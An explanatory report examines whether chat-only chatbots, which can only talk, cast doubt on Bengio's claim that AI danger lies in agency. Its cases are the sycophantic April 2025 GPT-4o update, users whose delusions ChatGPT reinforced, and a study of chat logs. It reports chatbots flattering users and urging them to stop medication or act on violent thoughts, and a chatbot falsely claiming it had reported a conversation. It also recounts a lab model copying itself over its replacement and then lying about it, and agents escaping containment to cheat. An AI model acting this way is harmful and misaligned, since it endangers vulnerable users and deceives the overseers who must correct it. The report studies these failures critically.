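# Serious harms to users of chat-only AI in 2024–2025, and what they show about danger without agency

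## What does the claim that danger lies in agency say?

In 2024 and 2025 a number of people came to serious harm after long conversations with chatbots. Some users developed delusions, or their existing delusions got worse. Families sued chatbot companies over suicides. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter people. For the most part these programs could only talk, so they affected the world through the people who read their replies.

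Those events seem to conflict with a prominent argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious damage. The argument's best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He holds that the gravest danger of advanced AI comes from agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals by acting on the world, and that researchers could build very capable systems without it. If chatbots hurt people merely by talking, the argument may be wrong, it may concern a different kind of danger, or the chatbots may have had more agency than they seemed to have. Deciding among these explanations requires understanding first how a chatbot works and then what the argument claims.

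### From language model to chatbot

A chatbot uses a language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. To write, the software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers adjust the settings in stages. During pretraining, they have the network predict the next piece of an enormous body of text and change the settings slightly after each attempt. Bengio's September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes this text as "a large fraction of everything ever digitized". The resulting network imitates text well but is a poor assistant. It will finish a half-written angry letter to a landlord, but it may follow a question with three more questions,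 because people often write questions in lists.

Developers turn the imitator into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of an assistant answering requests well. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and developers train another network to predict those ratings. The predictions serve as a reward signal, so training makes responses with high predicted ratings more likely and those with low ones less likely. In his April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared the whole process to training an actor, who learns to imitate people in pretraining and to please them in RLHF.

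A well-known side effect of pleasing people is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or of their own interests. Bengio explains that raters often score flattering text higher than true text. The model then endorses and strengthens a user's existing mistaken belief or strong feeling, an outcome he calls "sometimes tragic".

A chat-only system's outputs reach the world only as messages to a user. Developers make what the industry calls an agent by wrapping the same sort of model in ordinary software, known as scaffolding, which treats some of the model's output as commands. The software runs a search, edits a file or sends an email, then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. Many developers also train the model by trial and error on such tasks. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026)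 traces the commercial path from question answering to AI assistants and then to general-purpose agents that use tools.

### The three pillars of agency

In everyday usage, then, an agent is a model with tools. The research argument uses a stricter definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) bases agency on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The scheme builds on earlier work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

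Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. The paper's example of a mind without any is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious and may be very intelligent but cannot act. The example is slightly flawed, because many such patients can communicate by moving their eyes, and the paper counts communication as an affordance. It says that an AI shut inside an isolated computer still has some affordances because it can interact with its human operators. Internet access adds many more, and robots would add still more.

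Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to favour some outcomes in its environment over others. A chess program has it, since it favours winning over losing. Bengio and colleagues say that a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no goal if its developers reward it for putting a high probability on the correct label, whichever label that is, because its answers then depend only on the evidence. If the developers count errors about cats double, the program acquires a preference. A language model fresh from pretraining is like the first version of the sorter, because it models how people write. But Bengio and colleagues add that developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards, through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good replies) and RLHF. Even without that training, anyone can write a goal into the prompt at each turn and get roughly what a person with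 that goal would have written. By this definition, an ordinary chatbot already has some goal-directedness when people begin using it, though ChatGPT or the role-playing characters of Character.AI could have had more or less of it.

The remaining pillar, intelligence, covers knowledge and the ability to acquire it and reason with it. None of the three pillars requires consciousness. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he says this is shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight.

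### Why goals breed self-preservation

In this argument, the danger arises when all three pillars are high at once. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a system that plans well enough will identify staying switched on as a useful step, whatever its developers asked for. Theorists call such a step an instrumental goal. Gaining resources and control over its surroundings is also useful for almost any goal. People are an obstacle because they can switch the system off or retrain it. A system weaker than they are would do best to hide its aims until it no longer had to. This conflict follows from competent planning towards a goal that does not quite match what people want, and it does not require malice.

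Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons why an AI's goal may not match the one its designers intended, one for each way of training. When an AI is trained by reward, the reward signal is always an imperfect stand-in for what the designers meant, and the harder the system optimizes the signal, the further the two diverge. They compare the extreme case to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and, once grown, notices that it can simply take the fish. For an AI, the fish is a number in a computer's memory. A 2022 result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne implies that, under certain assumptions, the best long-run policy for a reward-maximizing agent is to seize control of that number and then stop anyone from interfering. When an AI is trained by imitation, it learns to continue human writing, including writing that expresses human goals such as self-preservation.

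This argument is about ideal planners, so applying it to real systems requires evidence. In his 2025 talk, Bengio relied on laboratory cases. In one, by the research group Apollo, a model found in its files that a new version would replace it, copied itself over the new version, and then told the human questioner that it did not know what had happened. The experimenters had arranged the situation, and the model could not actually escape. By September 2026, he could point to incidents outside such experiments, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Those incidents support the link between goals, tools and trouble, but they do not establish the extreme outcome, human extinction. Bengio calls the probability of extinction unknown and invokes the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back when the possible damage is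 extreme and nobody can say how likely it is.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose these dangers. Their central conclusion is that eliminating any one would therefore be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The conclusion is weaker than its premise, because if the dangers really require all three pillars, removing one should eliminate every category of risk rather than mitigate most of them. The caution makes sense because the pillars come in degrees, and engineers who try to remove one may only reduce it. For this reason, their own design restricts two of the pillars.

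### The proposed alternative and what it leaves out

That design is Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories that would explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how short they are. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the competing theories. It keeps no memory between queries. The training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human writing rather than copy it. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition consequence-invariance. The system is intended for scientific research and for guarding other AI systems,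 by estimating the harm an action might do and blocking it if the risk is too high. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as "very much not an assistant model", so how it would respond to a vulnerable user has to be inferred from the design. The design is also unfinished, since the 2026 paper gives requirements but no complete algorithm for the step that sorts claims from facts.

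The idea has two precursors. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed "oracle" AI, a system confined to answering questions, in 2012. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would show people their options and carry out none of them. Researchers who studied oracles often assumed a fully formed superintelligence and looked for ways to contain it, whereas Bengio and his co-authors want to train a system that never acquires goals.

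The 2025 paper focuses mostly on loss of control, because that risk could extend to human extinction, and it states that preventing misuse takes further measures. A malicious user could ask Scientist AI to help design a weapon or write persuasive material for mass manipulation. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. To prevent such misuse, the paper proposes using a second copy of the system as a filter, along with security, law and treaties, and it says that technical measures alone will not be enough.

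The formal argument that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026 is narrower still. It excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes. Their theorem covers only harm that a system could hardly cause by accident, because causing it takes either a very large error or many wrong safety judgements that fit together. One bad answer to one unhappy person would normally fall outside it. Bengio had drawn the same line in his talk the year before, when he allowed that "an AI makes a little mistake and maybe somebody dies" but said that his real worry was intentional harm carried out through many coordinated actions.

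### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The danger lies in agency" can mean at least three things, and the chatbot cases bear on each of them differently.

The narrow claim is that removing agency removes most loss-of-control risk. Bengio and colleagues say nearly this in their 2025 paper, and Bengio went a little further in his talk, saying that "all of the loss of control scenarios" involve agentic AI. Evidence against the narrow claim would be a system without goals of its own that people still could not correct or stop. For example, institutions could rely so heavily on a forecasting system without goals that nobody dares to switch it off. Even grave harm to a chatbot user is not evidence against the claim if the chatbot's maker can still retrain or withdraw it.

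The narrow claim has critics. Under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the paper, one commenter objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A network that grades chess moves is a classifier, but labelling its outputs "moves" makes it a player without changing anything inside it. A defender of the paper answered with a scale. At the top is a system trained on something like a company's share price, taking many actions a second over years. Reinforcement learning on current language models is many steps lower, and at the bottom are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, never on what those outputs cause. The critic accepted the scale but still doubted that the safeguards would hold at superhuman ability. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, also on LessWrong, likewise predicts that the system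 will suffer the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. If the scale is right, the narrow claim still holds as a matter of degree, with less risk the further training stays from real-world outcomes. That version is less tidy than a claim about removing one element entirely, but it is probably closer to what engineers could test.

The broad claim is that removing agency removes the main danger of AI, of whatever kind. Some of Bengio's phrases suggest this. The 2025 paper calls a strictly non-agentic system the safest form of AI, and Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, quotes his statement that LawZero's research will help to reduce the likelihood of dangers "including algorithmic bias, intentional misuse, and loss of human control". But reducing several dangers is not the same as removing the main one, and in the April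 2025 talk he warned that very intelligent machines could still be dangerous "in the wrong hands" even if nobody lost control of them. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the broad claim to him, though a reader who hears that non-agentic AI is "safe by design" may well come away believing it. Harm from AI systems would count against the claim if the systems caused the harm, if they lacked agency, and if the harm was large enough to be a candidate for the main danger. A handful of such cases could show that some danger remains, but not which danger is the greatest.

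The tool claim is that taking away an AI's tools is enough to take away its agency. The everyday use of "agent" suggests this, and so does a hasty reading of the pillars, in which affordances mean tools and removing any one pillar is enough. Bengio and his co-authors do not hold this view. In the 2025 paper, they allow that an isolated system can act through its operators, and they treat persuasion as one of the most dangerous skills an AI could have, since a system without robots would depend on people to do things for it. They also concede that even a question-answering oracle may count as an agent that works indirectly, because its users act on what it tells them. In the 2026 paper, they list sycophancy, which can endanger psychologically vulnerable users, among present-day examples of misalignment. They trace such problems to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour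 that no designer specified, and think RLHF makes that agency worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is correct, a chatbot can acquire some agency from its training before anyone gives it a tool. Evidence for it would be a chat-only system whose training had left it with a preference about how its users respond, and whose messages steered them accordingly.

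## What went wrong in the April 2025 ChatGPT update?

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an updated ChatGPT model and withdrew it within days because it praised people more or less regardless of what they told it. The company then publicly explained how its training had produced that behaviour. The episode is relevant to the hypothesis of Bengio and his co-authors that a model acquires unplanned agency when developers reward it for its effect on the people who judge it. The episode cannot settle the hypothesis, which controlled experiments test more directly, but it shows how such a reward can work in a product that 500 million people were using each week.

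The updated model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. Within a year of the launch, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name, so "GPT-4o" refers to several models that behaved differently.

### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and gave it little publicity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but The Decoder (2025) reported that he also admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promised a fix.

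Users soon posted examples. One told ChatGPT that they had diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment" (CNN, 2025). Another user announced a spiritual awakening and said they had stopped taking their medication. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." A third proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" (Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*), and the user said it had also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

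These examples come from users' screenshots and anecdotes, and some users were clearly joking or testing the system. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Playing along with a joke about a toaster is harmless, but the reply about medication could have reached someone who really had stopped treatment. Better evidence than any screenshot is OpenAI's acknowledgement that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

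By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Engineers can do this quickly because it requires no retraining. Willison guessed that they had deleted the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI did not confirm it. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first.

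OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. After the rollback, a CNN journalist asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that there is no evidence that any human is literally divine. This is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because she asked only a single question. One user had reported that GPT-4o began insisting that they were a divine messenger only after an hour of conversation.

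### How the training tipped towards flattery

Each update to GPT-4o involved another round of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards the model using a weighted combination of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' behaviour. What the model learns depends on the weights as much as on the signals.

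The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

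An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. Now suppose engineers are considering three changes, each of which would shift ten percentage points of weight from the primary signal to user ratings. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.58, but all three together reduce the primary signal's weight to 60% and put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.66 to 0.64. Training would then make flattery more common, although nobody had chosen it and separate tests of the three changes would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed its real weights, and some of the real changes concerned data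 and memory, so the actual interaction was surely more complicated.

A thumbs-up shows how someone felt on reading an answer, but not whether the advice turned out badly a month later. OpenAI made this point in its first explanation of the update, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". There it described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its later explanation it called them an additional signal. The update probably strengthened an influence that users' ratings already had.

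Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) classifies the result as reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. The model doesn't have to plan this, because ordinary training on a reward signal can produce it.

OpenAI's explanations may make training's role in the flattery seem more certain than it is. The company called its analysis an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from that prompt rather than from training.

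OpenAI is most tentative about memory, a feature that stores details about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The update changed when and how GPT-4o saved these details. Storing a user's pet theory could plausibly help the model return to it and praise it again. OpenAI says memory worsens the effects of sycophancy "in some cases" but that it has no evidence of a broad increase, and it gives no examples or figures.

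### Why the review missed it

OpenAI checked new models in four ways before release. Offline evaluations scored a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked with the model and judged how it came across. In A/B tests, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

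The offline test results generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company says that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The safety tests mostly covered users who wanted to hurt somebody else, but in this case the user was the person at risk.

The A/B tests looked good too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Such a test could hardly have exposed this fault, because it measured much the same approval that training had just rewarded, and a flattering model will do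 well in both if people like flattery.

In spot checks, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that account is right, OpenAI overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem.

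The AI newsletter Interconnects attributes the release to OpenAI's lack of a metric that showed the model was odd. OpenAI did lack one, but that explains only part of the failure, because people inside the company had noticed the oddness anyway. A suitable test was also feasible in 2025, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

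In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even on the strength of testers' impressions and even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- invite volunteers to try some models before release;
- broaden its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
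- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Outsiders could not easily check any of this. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, had already reported that experts saw no easy fix.

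The next major model, GPT-5, gave some evidence in August 2025 that OpenAI had followed through. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, so that training explicitly discouraged flattery. For an October update, OpenAI added evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health. Commercial pressure continued, however. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had done well on daily return visits, among other measures.

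### The versions before and after

The worst version was available for less than a week, too short a time to account for most of the harms that users and families have reported. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Lawdragon (2026), a legal publication, notes that he died in April, less than three weeks before the rollback. Other users had crises in the summer, long after that version was withdrawn.

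Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were at fault, and eWeek traced the complaints to the update of 27 March. Keeping GG was a product decision. OpenAI could withdraw a model within about a day of deciding to, so the episode does not weaken the narrow claim.

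A lawsuit over a murder and suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" GPT-4o to be sycophantic from its launch in May 2024, almost a year before the April 2025 update (Fortune, 2025). No court had tested this allegation when the plaintiffs made it, and people suing over a design have a reason to date its faults early.

Tests give firmer evidence about the period after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5's standard model with the latest GPT-4o on a sycophancy test where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI acknowledged that editing a system prompt, as it did for a quick fix in April, has less effect than further training. It gave no score for HH, so these figures don't show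 how much the rollback itself reduced sycophancy.

An independent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded each reply. When bad behaviour such as flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions was weighted by severity, GPT-4o produced three times as much per turn as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then produced something that it said looked like "a real internal leak". GPT-4o suggested seeking help most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn.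 The study used only 14 opening prompts, and its graders agreed only moderately with each other.

Users disagreed about which versions of ChatGPT were sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts from July to December 2025, along with their comments. One user blamed GPT-4o for convincing people that they were geniuses, another said GPT-5 agreed with everything, and a third remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and thought the flattery had started after May. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so the posts show that complaints persisted but not how common the behaviour was. VentureBeat reported on a benchmark that found sycophancy in GPT-4o and every rival model tested.

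None of these tests can establish how ChatGPT behaved in March 2025, when some of the reported harms began. Kirgis and colleagues found that even a model's name and the date of testing are a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface, which developers use to connect their software to a model, as it did in the chat window. GPT-5's behaviour through that interface changed from mostly bad to mostly good between August and October, although its name stayed the same. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI removed the programming-interface version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o in February 2026, the same month it retired the model from ChatGPT.

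## What happened to users whose delusions were reinforced by chatbots?

Rolling back the April update did not stop chatbots from reinforcing users' delusions. That spring, some users were entering what researchers now call a delusional spiral, an extended conversation in which someone grows steadily more confident in a false belief. Two of the best-documented cases are Eugene Torres, who came to believe he lived in a simulated world, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks's spiral began on 6 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI started restoring the older GPT-4o.

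### Eugene Torres and the simulated world

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He later asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world we experience is a digital simulation. ChatGPT seemed to confirm the theory and told him that he was one of the "Breakers", "souls seeded into false systems to wake them ...". The paper also models how agreement alone could mislead a user.

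The conversation then moved from metaphysics to advice. Ha (2025), in *Spiraling with ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT encouraged Torres to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, and that he followed this advice. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* adds that ChatGPT called ketamine, an anaesthetic that can distort perception, a "temporary pattern liberator". When Torres asked whether complete belief would protect him during an act that would ordinarily be fatal, ChatGPT assured him that it would, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

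Torres eventually became suspicious and confronted ChatGPT, which replied that it had lied to and manipulated him. This reply is poor evidence of what went on inside the model, because ChatGPT had also agreed with Torres when he suspected that the world was fake. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says that the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions, but not how completely or for how long.

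*Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, treats the delusion as one Torres and ChatGPT built together, since their picture of reality became more elaborate as they talked. That is plausible, but the public evidence is limited, and these accounts rely on a single New York Times investigation. They describe Torres as having no history of mental illness, although he was taking anti-anxiety medication, and ChatGPT's advice to take more ketamine implies that he was already using it.

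### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Brooks's case is easier to follow because outsiders have studied his full transcript. Milton (2026) reconstructs the case almost day by day in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks, a father of three in Cobourg, Ontario, recruited staff for construction companies. He had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and, after his marriage ended in 2022, talk through his feelings.

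On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT told him "You've just pierced the veil" within 36 messages of his first question.

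Brooks and ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT suggested trying it on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a limited space, and guided Brooks through running code he did not understand. Within days it told him that they had broken modern encryption and that he must warn the authorities. ChatGPT wrote disclosure packages, and on 15 May Brooks himself sent them to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. He also called himself an "independent cryptography researcher" on LinkedIn at ChatGPT's suggestion.

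Almost nobody answered him. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking through the curtains for a black van before going out. Later it claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space, and he contacted dozens of astronomers.

Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times, by Futurism's count. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users, recounts that when he pointed out that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT listed Leonardo da Vinci and Michael Faraday and argued that formal education often teaches people "what to think, not how to think". On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. "No, I'm not role-playing," it replied, "and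 you're not hallucinating this." He later wrote that he needed human help and had lost his mind, and it responded with more compliments. After his brother told him that he seemed manic and grandiose, ChatGPT wrote a long message that included a section on why he was not experiencing delusions of grandeur.

Checking his theory with Gemini, Google's chatbot, ended Brooks's delusion, but only on the second attempt. He first asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, his mind would be operating at a level "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the claims neutrally, as a hypothetical case. This time Gemini put the chance that they were true close to zero. He pasted answers back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was fake. Gemini had given him both assessments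 within about a week, so the wording of his question probably mattered more than which company's chatbot he asked.

ChatGPT then apologized at length and wrote him documents with titles such as "gaslighting log". It also told him it had reported the conversation and that somebody at OpenAI was reviewing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole transcript, found that ChatGPT had repeatedly made such false claims (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not file such reports.

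Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They rated 86% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. The test supports the conclusion that OpenAI could have detected the pattern, but not Milton's stronger conclusion that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral. It is harder to say whether a warning would have persuaded Brooks, who had already dismissed one from his brother.

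Brooks had no history of mental illness. The episode lasted 19 days, and by the end he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT. He barely ate, slept badly, used up a week of holiday and smoked cannabis to calm himself, with ChatGPT's encouragement. His children noticed that he had withdrawn from them. He kept his job during the episode but found it hard to concentrate afterwards, and he resigned at the end of 2025.

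When he complained to OpenAI, a member of its support staff replied that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". In November 2025 he sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". The company had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

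### The Human Line Project

After his recovery, Brooks posted warnings online, and one of them reached Étienne Brisson, a young entrepreneur from Quebec. Someone in Brisson's family had come to believe he was in love with a chatbot, and Brisson had co-founded the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports people in similar situations and campaigns for policy change. Brisson contacted Brooks, and within two months their informal community had 60 members. They then opened a server on the chat platform Discord to reach more people, and by January 2026 the group had more than 200 members.

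That figure counts members, not confirmed cases. People find the group through social media, press coverage or one another, and describe their own experiences. Some members are there for someone else, and many of the women are seeking help for a man in their life. Publicity could therefore enlarge the group even if the number of people being harmed stayed the same. People who still believe their delusions also have little reason to join.

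The members' stories do show that Brooks's case was not the only one. Joe Alary, also from Ontario, spent more than 25,000 Canadian dollars on computing equipment while a chatbot told him that he was close to a unified theory of physics. He was taken to a psychiatric ward and prescribed mood stabilizers, but refused to take them after the chatbot agreed with his doubts. Tom Millar, a former prison officer, already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT called him a visionary physicist. He also spent time in a psychiatric ward, and recognized the delusion only after his wife left him.

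### What the chat logs of 19 users contain

The Human Line Project also shared transcripts, with members' consent, with a research team based mainly at Stanford University. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) combines these with logs from volunteers who answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. The remaining logs came from 19 people and contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from chats with GPT-5.

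The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of every log and drew up 28 codes for features a message might have, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so a Gemini model read each one along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match, but codes about harm generally needed at least nine.

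The researchers checked the results against their own judgement of 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans themselves. But the humans confirmed only 164 of the 250 matches in the sample, so some of the study's percentages are probably too high.

By this method, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied feelings or sentience, and such messages appeared in all but one of the logs. One message read, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient within them.

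More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some mark of sycophancy, but one of the most common marks was summarizing what the user had just said, which ordinary helpful answers often do too. It is more telling that 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so they cannot say how unusual either figure is.

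Two researchers checked by hand every message flagged for talk of suicide or violence. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which users expressed thoughts of harming others. The chatbots handled the messages about harming others much worse than those about suicide or self-harm.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
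|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for self-harm, pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The responses overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The last figure, the rate at which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, is also uncertain. The paper gives it as a third of cases in two places but as 17% elsewhere, perhaps by confusion with the nearly identical rate for discouragement. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

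After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. This analysis cannot show whether affection keeps people talking or people who talk for hours become affectionate.

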